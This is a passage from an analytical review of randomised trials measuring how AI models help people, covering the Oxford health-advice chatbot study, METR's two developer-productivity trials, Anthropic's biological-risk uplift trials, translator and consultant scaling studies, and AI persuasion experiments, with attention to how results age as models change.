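To find out where things went wrong, Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for mentions of relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario |
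|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when given the full scenario and the best in conversation, though the differences in conversation are within the margin of error. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario, but in only about 69 per cent when participants had to describe the problem. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so at least half of the correct suggestions were left out. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7 per cent correct, which suggests they could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

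### The dispute over outdated models

Soon after publication, the columnist Kevin Roose objected that the study covered only those three models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* discussed his objection and noted that ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar argument in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The spokesperson said that the company had phased out the tested model, and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

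The last claim is the most relevant, but it comes from the company's own data and gives no starting rate. Six times as many could mean a rise from 5 to 30 per cent of conversations or from 15 to 90.

Senior author Adam Mahdi gave the Oxford team's reply in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." Bean told the New York Times that users shouldn't have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask for missing information, as doctors do.

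This reply works well for naming conditions, where the models alone already scored close to the maximum. It works less well for choosing a course of action. Even when given the full scenario, the models alone chose correctly only 56.3 per cent of the time, so a better model could help people directly, with no change in how they talk to it.

The argument also has a gap, because a failure in the exchange between person and model could disappear when the model changes. A newer model might ask better questions, offer fewer wrong suggestions or explain the right one more clearly. Bean's own remedy is to change the chatbots, so he evidently thinks the failure can be fixed.

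Suppose a new model asks follow-up questions so well that it mentions a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations, as it would if given the full scenario. If participants still include only half of those suggestions in their answers, about 48 per cent of them will name a relevant condition. Judging by the odds ratio, the control group did about as well. Better questions alone would then make the chatbot only about as useful as a search engine. Participants might keep more of the suggestions if the model offered fewer wrong ones, but that would be a separate improvement, which OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions doesn't measure.

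In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter sensibly separates findings that go out of date from findings that last. He dismisses the ranking of the three models because GPT-4o's lead over Command R+ is no guide to how GPT-5.4 compares with Command A. (He mistakes the average number of conditions people named for a success rate, but this doesn't affect the point.) He finds it more interesting that all three did poorly with users, and most interesting that all three did much better without them, because a failure shared by different models is less likely to be a quirk of one. He also thinks that anyone who claims GPT-5.4 has solved the problem needs solid experimental data. That seems right, because a model's being newer is a reason to repeat the test but doesn't show how it would perform.

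### Tests of the reply on newer models

The direct test would be to repeat the Oxford trial with a later model. Most of the evidence on later models instead comes from tests without human participants, and the Oxford trial gives a reason to be wary of those. Bean and colleagues reran their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did well in different scenarios.

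The closest thing to a test with real users is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomised 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. The users described their own symptoms, and the study ran from June 2025 to April 2026. In the basic version, which reflected Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions, the user led the conversation. The other four had instructions to keep asking questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All four were more accurate than the basic version, by an average of 27.57 per cent. It made no clear difference whether the chatbot worked through the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own.

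This supports the Oxford team's explanation, since changing only the conversation made a large difference. It also shows that the failure can be at least partly fixed without a more capable model. But it covers only the first of the two losses. Breda and colleagues checked whether the chatbot's list of five conditions contained the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a healthcare provider. They did not test whether the user came away with the right idea, and they had no control group without AI. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also an old model by the time the study ended, so the study is better evidence about interviewing than about the newest chatbots.

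*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes the same weakness in medical benchmarks, which give the model a tidy case that somebody else has already put together. In real consultations, the doctor has to put the case together by asking questions. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and uses scripted patient messages to check whether newer ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models ask the key questions first. Such a test can identify a model that fails to ask, but because the patients are scripted, it can't show whether a frightened person would answer usefully or follow the advice.

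A separate dispute partly tested OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions. An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, found that the product underestimated the severity of 52 per cent of emergencies. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recounts that a member of OpenAI's health team objected that the evaluation had forced the model to pick an answer after a single message. When OpenAI reran the cases and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more context in over 80 per cent of the apparently dangerous ones. The objection to the original test is fair, but asking for context is only the start of good advice. With no real patient to reply, the rerun couldn't show how the conversations would have ended.

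There is at least one small counterexample, though it is a single conversation and proves very little either way. OpenAI told The Washington Post that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had improved significantly at asking follow-up questions. For the newspaper's *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, a reporter then retested a question about fainting on the latest ChatGPT in mid-November, and it again failed to ask what the person meant by fainting. A doctor who had given the original answer a 6 gave the new answer a 7 because it sent the person straight to the emergency room.

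The 2024 models did badly at recommending a course of action on their own, and newer ones may not be much better. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement with newer models. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a similar experiment in which GPT-5 gave both right and wrong recommendations for identical text in 42 per cent of cases.

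The Oxford trial found something similar with GPT-4o. Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, in similar words. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. The second participant had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly, which is an important sign, but the first had already reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. If newer models still vary this much on identical text, inconsistent advice is still a concern, although the tests of newer models used different cases from the Oxford ones and had no human users.

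A large Chinese trial has a design much better suited to addressing the dispute. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of 1 July 2025. According to Veeva, a company that republishes the entry, the trial compares using DeepSeek with using an ordinary search engine, and makes further comparisons with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. This would allow the same breakdown as in the Oxford study, with a different model family and population.

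Repeating the Oxford trial would be cheap by the standards of laboratory work. Participants received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, and data collection took less than eight weeks. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Mahdi compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is apt, except that a medicine's formula stays the same after approval, while developers keep replacing AI models with newer ones.

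## Trials repeated as models change

METR has run its trial of AI coding tools twice, while the dispute over health advice lacks this kind of repeat. The estimate moved from a slowdown in early 2025 to a probable speedup in late 2025. METR doesn't trust the later figure, mainly because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI.

### Two trials of the same question

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers had to describe each task before the toss, so they couldn't redefine it afterwards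 to suit the tools.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Becker and colleagues wrote that future models might well speed up developers in the same setting. One participant warned in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

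METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The basic method was the same, but much else had changed.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Projects | Large and mature | More varied, including smaller and newer ones |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
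| AI tools | Mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | The latest tools, with growing use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: -18% (-38% to +9%); new: -4% (-15% to +9%) |

METR describes the returning developers' result as a "speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18 per cent less time. The original estimate for this group was that tasks took 19 per cent longer. METR's notation is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, wrongly reports that the follow-up left the group's estimate "essentially unchanged", perhaps because 19 and 18 are so close.

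Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence of a speedup on its own. The difference between the returning and new developers could also easily be due to chance.

### Why METR distrusts the later result

More developers than before declined to join METR's trial because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

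Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5 per cent of the time on ten of them and 50 per cent on the other ten. The average saving is 27.5 per cent. If the developer holds back five of the tasks with large savings, the average saving in the trial will be only 20 per cent. The coin toss can't correct this, because it only covers the tasks that developers submit.

The early-2025 trial had some of the same problem. The participant who warned against citing its result also admitted to withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19 per cent figure may therefore overstate how much AI slowed the work. If withholding became more common between the trials, as METR believes, comparing their results would also understate the improvement.

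METR thinks developers refused mainly because their expectations of AI had risen, but that the pay cut probably contributed. It's hard to know by how much. A developer who would accept slower work for $150 an hour may not accept it for $50.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandoned the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short and AI would look less useful than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often did unrelated work while an agent was running. METR concludes that its estimates of the speedup from AI are probably too low, and that the data are only very weak evidence of how much faster AI had made developers since early 2025.

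In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's public data to estimate roughly how missing tasks and developers affected the measured time saving. The saving was 6 per cent across the whole sample, 12 per cent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent for the rest. The developer whom AI helped most saved an estimated 25 per cent. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall saving to about 20 per cent.

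TFD deliberately made choices that favoured a large speedup, and doesn't present 20 per cent as a best guess. Even so, 20 per cent may not be an upper limit. AI saves 90 per cent of the time on a task that takes 20 hours without it and two hours with it, and the number of such tasks missing from the trial can't be calculated from the tasks that were submitted.

### Comparing the two results

AI multiplied the time a task took by 1.19 in early 2025 and, for returning developers, by 0.82 in late 2025. The time with AI, relative to the time without it, therefore fell by about 31 per cent between the trials (0.82 / 1.19 ≈ 0.69).

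Calculating an interval for this ratio requires logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174 and that of 0.82 is -0.198, a difference of -0.372. The published intervals imply standard errors, a measure of chance variation, of about 0.079 and 0.144. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 0.079² + 0.144², or about 0.164. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference runs from -0.694 to -0.051, which converts back to a ratio between 0.50 and 0.95. On this calculation, the change between the trials is only just statistically significant, and the late-2025 result alone is not.

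The estimates aren't independent, because ten people took part in both trials. If the same people tend to gain more from AI each time, the true interval is somewhat narrower. A more serious problem is that the 1.19 covers all 16 original developers, while the 0.82 covers only the ten who came back. If AI had slowed the six who left more than it slowed the other ten, their absence would explain part of the apparent improvement. METR has released both datasets, so anyone could recalculate the early-2025 figure for just the ten who returned.

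Even a perfect comparison of the same ten people wouldn't isolate the effect of better models. The products changed along with the models, from assistants inside a code editor to agents that do longer stretches of work by themselves. The developers had also had more time to practise, and only 44 per cent of the original group had used Cursor before the first trial. They may also have become slower or less patient when working without AI, which would increase its measured advantage even if the models stayed the same. One developer in the later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

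Trials can also disagree when nothing about AI has changed, because they recruit different people, use different tasks and measure outcomes differently. A statistical reanalysis of METR's early-2025 trial estimated how large such disagreements might be. A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis used the typical variation found in collections of medical and economic trials. Under its narrowest assumptions, a new trial of the same early-2025 tools could find anything from tasks taking half as long with AI to tasks taking 2.4 times as long. The reanalysis estimated a 66 to 79 per cent probability that AI slowed down developers like those in the trial on average.

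By that standard, a ratio of 0.69 between two trials is not unusual. The borrowed variation is probably too large for METR's returning developers, because the same organisation used much the same method with some of the same people. It is better suited to comparisons between teams. If one group reports a slowdown in 2025 and another reports a speedup in 2026, the models may have improved, but the two trials might have disagreed even with the same models.

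### Anthropic's series of biological-risk trials

Anthropic repeats its trials to help decide what safeguards a new model needs. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

Participants have up to two days to complete a written planning exercise about biological weapons. The control group uses only basic internet resources, while the other participants can also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte grade the plans against a detailed rubric. For the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic used groups of eight to ten people. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic reports uplift as the ratio of each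 group's score to the control group's score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

The format seems much the same as in the previous round, which tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Deloitte had updated its rubric. Anthropic gives Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53 under the updated rubric, so Deloitte had apparently regraded the older plans. This was good practice, because otherwise a higher score could have come from more lenient grading rather than a better model. However, the Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the one it released.

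With groups this small, the ratios are very uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points around both the control group's score and Opus 4's. If these are 95 per cent intervals, Opus 4's uplift could be anywhere from roughly 1.4 to 4.4. That range extends well past 2.8, the most uplift Anthropic considers acceptable, but stops short of 5, the level at which it sees a significant additional risk. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If those eight to ten people had scored 20 per cent instead of 25, and Opus 4's score had stayed the same, the uplift would have been 3.15. Anthropic treated the result as too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, which seems sensible for such a small trial.

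Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to a 2023 experiment with a similar design, which found no significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic points out that models had improved substantially since then. This plausibly explains the change, but the comparison is looser than METR's because the two experiments had different participants and may have used different grading standards. Anthropic also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot that showed no sign of uplift. The pilot could hardly have detected any, because it had only eight participants and everyone did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks.

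By April 2026 the exercises had changed. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials under new names. According to *Section 2*, an outside reader's summary of that documentation, participants in one trial made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. So results don't necessarily improve with every release. But if the groups were as small as in 2025, a difference of one error between two models could easily be chance. These figures and the 2025 ratios don't form a single trend, because the exercise and the measure are both different.

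Anthropic publishes average scores but withholds some of its thresholds and results on biological and other weapons risks because it considers them too sensitive. It shares the full assessment with outside testers. Withholding them is understandable, but it means outsiders can't do for Anthropic's trials what TFD did for METR's.

### Trials on a schedule

Both series developed in response to particular needs, without a fixed timetable. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes a regular programme for biology, with a large trial about every six months and benchmarks for each model released in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a reasonable guide to what people can do.

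Righetti argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff, particularly people who can run a complicated operation day to day. At $1.9 million each, the price of the Active Site laboratory trial, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share. For comparison, he puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so giving participants one more model adds little.

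Even on this timetable, if each paper took about six months to come out, as Active Site's did, the latest published result would always describe models from six to twelve months earlier.

Righetti therefore limits the proposal to cases in which companies can meaningfully reverse their release decisions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters if a later trial gives a worrying result, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A company can't tighten the filters once people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves. Trial results that arrive six months after such a release are too late to prevent harm, however good the trial is. They are also too late if even a short period of misuse could be catastrophic.

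Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they perform as new models come out. The laboratory, staff and ethical approvals would already be in place when a model appeared, which would remove much of the delay. But each model would have fewer participants. If Active Site had divided the 77 people in its AI group equally among the four frontier models that came out during its trial, each model would have had about 19, far too few for a task that only around one participant in 20 completes.

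Medicine has dealt with a similar problem in surgery and medical devices, where the technique keeps improving during the trial. In 2000 Lilford and colleagues proposed "tracker studies" for such technologies. Researchers would start randomising patients early, add new versions to the comparison as they appeared, and follow the results as they built up instead of waiting for a sample size fixed in advance. Platform trials, which became well known during the Covid-19 pandemic, do something similar for drugs. One protocol runs for years, treatments join and leave it, and several can share a control group.

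A continuous AI trial would be a kind of platform trial, and it would need the same care with its control group. Suppose the control group's success rate rises steadily from 20 per cent at the start of the year to 30 per cent at the end because search engines have improved. A new model is added in December, and 40 per cent of the participants who use it succeed. The model's uplift is 10 percentage points when measured against control participants from December, but 15 points when measured against the whole year's control group, which averages 25 per cent. The extra 5 points come from the improvement in search engines. Researchers therefore have to keep recruiting control participants for as long as new models are added, and compare each model's users with control participants from the same months.

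The medical designs don't fit AI trials perfectly, because an AI provider can alter or withdraw a model midway through a study, and people who join in the second year may have had an extra year of practice with chatbots.

### What to hold constant

A repeated trial has to hold constant anything whose change readers could mistake for progress in AI, including the kind of participant, how tasks are chosen, the time allowed, the pay, the outcome measured and the grading rules. There may have been good reasons for METR's pay cut and Deloitte's new rubric, but each made the next result harder to compare with the last.

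When a team repeats a trial, the model has to change, and usually the product does too. METR could have isolated the model's effect more cleanly by making developers use the newest model inside the early-2025 version of Cursor, but few people were working that way by the end of the year. The team can still use the same rule for choosing the model and product each time. It might commit to the highest-scoring public model on the day enrolment opens, in whatever product the provider recommends for the task. Participants' experience with AI will also rise whatever the team does, so the best it can do is measure that experience the same way each time.

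The control group's tools are harder to decide, because a trial could reasonably measure either of two effects. If the team blocks all AI in every round, it can estimate what AI adds compared with having none. If it allows whatever people normally use, it can estimate what a particular model adds to the tools in ordinary use at the time. Anthropic assesses biological risk against the tools available in 2023, so its baseline is fixed in principle, but a control group that browses today's internet may no longer match it. METR has a milder version of this problem because its early-2025 rules let developers use search engines, including ones with some AI built in, in the tasks without AI.

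Sometimes a fixed element has to change, for example because a rubric contains a mistake or the tasks have leaked into new models' training data. The team can then run the old and new versions side by side once, or regrade earlier work, as Deloitte seems to have done, and publish both results.

METR's plans for fixing its design involve trade-offs of this kind. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Or it could randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expects it to put off even more developers and to make a real effect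 harder to detect.

### When nobody will join a control group

If too few people will work without AI, researchers can compare developers' records before and after they started using it. This is how He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at one software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.)

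The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared the change in each developer's pull requests after adopting AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while the comparison group goes from 10 to 12, the developer has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the group by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or 1.25.

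By this method, AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. Few trials last long enough to measure that later gain. He and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, since a short study would mostly pick up the first 12 per cent.

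However, developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. They chose when to start and how much to use it, and early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues. The method accounts for lasting differences between people, but it can't rule out that developers used more AI because they were busy, rather than getting more done because they used AI. The estimates also vary with the method. Two alternatives that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size.

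The study is least informative about what each new model added, which is the question that matters most for ageing trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during the 28 months, but the company's logs don't record which model a developer used, and everybody was using AI more as time went on. As a check, He and colleagues added a fake release in August 2025, when they say no model came out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out that month, so the check is weaker than they suggest. Their conclusion that the effects of individual releases can't be separated still seems right, because the releases coincided with a steep rise in use that would have looked much the same whichever model had caused it.

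Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work. They got larger over the period, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure would miss slower damage to the code. In *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, Kim reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased pull requests by 65 per cent but increased finished software releases by only 20 per cent.

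He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections from 2022 onwards, but in older ones the increase was about 12 per cent and wasn't statistically significant. This is compatible with the slowdown METR found on mature projects in early 2025, and is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between studies to better models.

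METR doesn't appear to have published a third developer trial, and its later work relies on other evidence. From records of coding sessions in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff finished AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound, because people use AI most where it saves the most time. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more valuable AI had made their work. On its *Featured Research* page, METR gives the median answer as 1.4 to 2 times and advises scepticism about its size. This advice is sensible, because developers in the early-2025 trial believed AI had reduced the time they took by 20 per cent when it had increased it by 19 per cent.

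Figures from inside AI companies are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure and standard economic assumptions to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. METR later spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, put their speedup in October at up to twelve times, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take much of the analysis on trust.

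Developers who refuse to join a trial that could assign them to work without AI might still join one that randomly assigns them this year's model or last year's. Such a trial would measure how much the new model adds over the old one, but not the total effect of using AI.

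## Trials that test several models at once

Researchers can randomly assign each participant to one of several models of different capability and measure how the outcome changes from the weakest model to the strongest. The simplest version gives some developers this year's model and others last year's. Every model is tested with the same kind of participant, on the same tasks and over the same dates, which was not the case across METR's two developer trials.

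Researchers place each model on a scale of capability, such as the Epoch index or the amount of computation used to train it (its training compute), and fit a line through the outcomes. The main result is the line's slope, which is the average change in the outcome for each step up the scale. Because all the models contribute to one line, each needs fairly few users. Two dozen people per model would be far too few to rank 13 models, but might be enough to show a trend.

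Random assignment makes the users comparable, but the models still differ in age, developer and many other ways besides compute, so a trend of better results with more compute doesn't prove that compute caused the improvement. A trial of 13 models also has only 13 data points for fitting that trend, however many people take part.

Participants may also react to a model's reputation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told 162 people they had a particular model but often gave them a different one from the same family. Users' ratings followed their expectations more than the model's performance. Researchers testing several models should therefore hide the models' names if they can, and grade the work instead of asking users how good the model was.

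### Translators, consultants and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) tested 13 language models with 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each participant translated one text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more with an assigned model or, in the control group, without AI. Three experienced translators graded each text out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

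The average text took 601 seconds without AI and 414 seconds with it. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a 12.3 per cent reduction in time, a grade 0.25 points higher (0.18 standard deviations), and a 16.1 per cent increase in earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality.

Most of the time saving went to slower translators. Those who had taken longer than the median on the first text took 21.1 per cent less time for each tenfold increase in compute. The faster half took 4.9 per cent less, which wasn't clearly different from zero. A team that had recruited only fast translators might have concluded that better models make little difference.

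In a later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied consultants, data analysts and managers. More than 500 of them did a task typical of their profession, such as correcting a junior analyst's report, either with one of 13 models or without AI. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and participants earned $15, or $30 for good work. Merali had registered a plan to test 16 models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers.

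Merali's main finding is that each year of progress in AI models reduced the time per task by about 8 per cent (p ≈ 0.04). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched. Merali dated each model by the number of months between that launch and the model's release, and gave the control group a value of zero.

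Suppose people without AI take 30 minutes, and people using models from months 12, 24 and 36 all take 24 minutes. The newest model is no better than the oldest. But if the four groups are the same size and the group without AI is placed at month 0, a straight line fitted to their times still falls by 1.8 minutes a year, because all three models save time compared with no AI.

Merali's analysis by training compute leaves out the control group, and its result is much less certain. Among 316 AI users, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time. The standard error implies an interval from 16 per cent less time to 6 per cent more, which includes both the translators' 12.3 per cent and no gain. None of the estimates for analysts, managers and consultants was distinguishable from zero, though analysts and managers seemed to get faster with larger models and consultants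 slower.

Merali also attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms. The algorithm share is what remains after subtracting the compute estimate from the yearly estimate. Only the yearly estimate includes the control group, so some of the gain credited to algorithms may be the benefit of having any AI.

The grades show a similar discrepancy. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, they rose by 0.38 points a year when the control group was included. Among AI users alone, they didn't rise with compute.

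The models themselves were still improving. When Merali had them do the same tasks alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than six out of seven. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people working without it. In a summary of the research, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali suggests that users limit the gains from better models. Benchmark scores may therefore be a poor substitute for a trial.

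Merali goes further and argues that participants made the strongest models' work worse. That is possible, but participants may also never have received answers as good as those the models produced alone. Participants in the British health-advice trial often left out information the model needed, and these professionals could have done the same. An answer as good as the best models' own would usually have earned the bonus, so participants had a clear reason to submit one if they received it and recognised its quality.

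Gains were also weak on what Merali calls agentic tasks, which involve several steps and outside tools, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on these tasks fell by an estimated 4.8 per cent a year, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 10.7 per cent on the other tasks. Participants had only a text chatbot with little access to tools, and Merali acknowledges that the results may understate what current models can do. Giving every model the same interface makes the comparison fair but can remove the features that make newer products better.

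### Persuasion with larger and better-trained models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

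Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). The models spanned more than four such increases, a much wider range than most repeated trials could cover.

Large and small models differ in more than scale. One difference is post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave a set of open models identical post-training for conversation, so that mainly scale differed between them. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models with their developers' own post-training, it added 0.32 points (interval -1.18 to 1.85).

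The second interval is too wide to show that scale no longer matters for commercial models. But compute alone was a poor guide to how persuasive these models were, and they are the ones most people use. Their compute figures are also partly guesswork, because the companies don't publish them and the team relied mostly on outside estimates.

The newest version of GPT-4o in the study, from March 2025, was more persuasive than Grok-3, which had about twelve times its estimated compute. It was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the team believed that the two versions differed only in post-training. Scale had a fairly small effect compared with some of the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested:

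| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.19 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Choosing, from a dozen or more draft replies, the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Tailoring the argument to the participant | 0.43 |

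Choosing between draft replies raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuasion trial can therefore go out of date without anyone training a larger model. A new prompt or an update released under the same model name may be enough.

These results also cast doubt on training compute as a measure of which models are more capable, because it doesn't reflect improvements in post-training. An index of benchmark scores might reflect them, but a model can get better at mathematics or coding without becoming more persuasive.

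### Expert humans as a fixed comparison

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They used six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the main results combine the models instead of estimating a trend across them.

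AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. It shifted them by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

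In the first two experiments the AI effect averaged 13.9 points, compared with 11.76 for the best version of GPT-4o in 2025. The difference can't be attributed to a year of progress alone, because the 2026 team gave every model the fact-based instructions that had worked best in 2025, whereas the earlier figure averages over eight different prompts. The control groups also differed. A trial that tests old and new models side by side avoids this problem.

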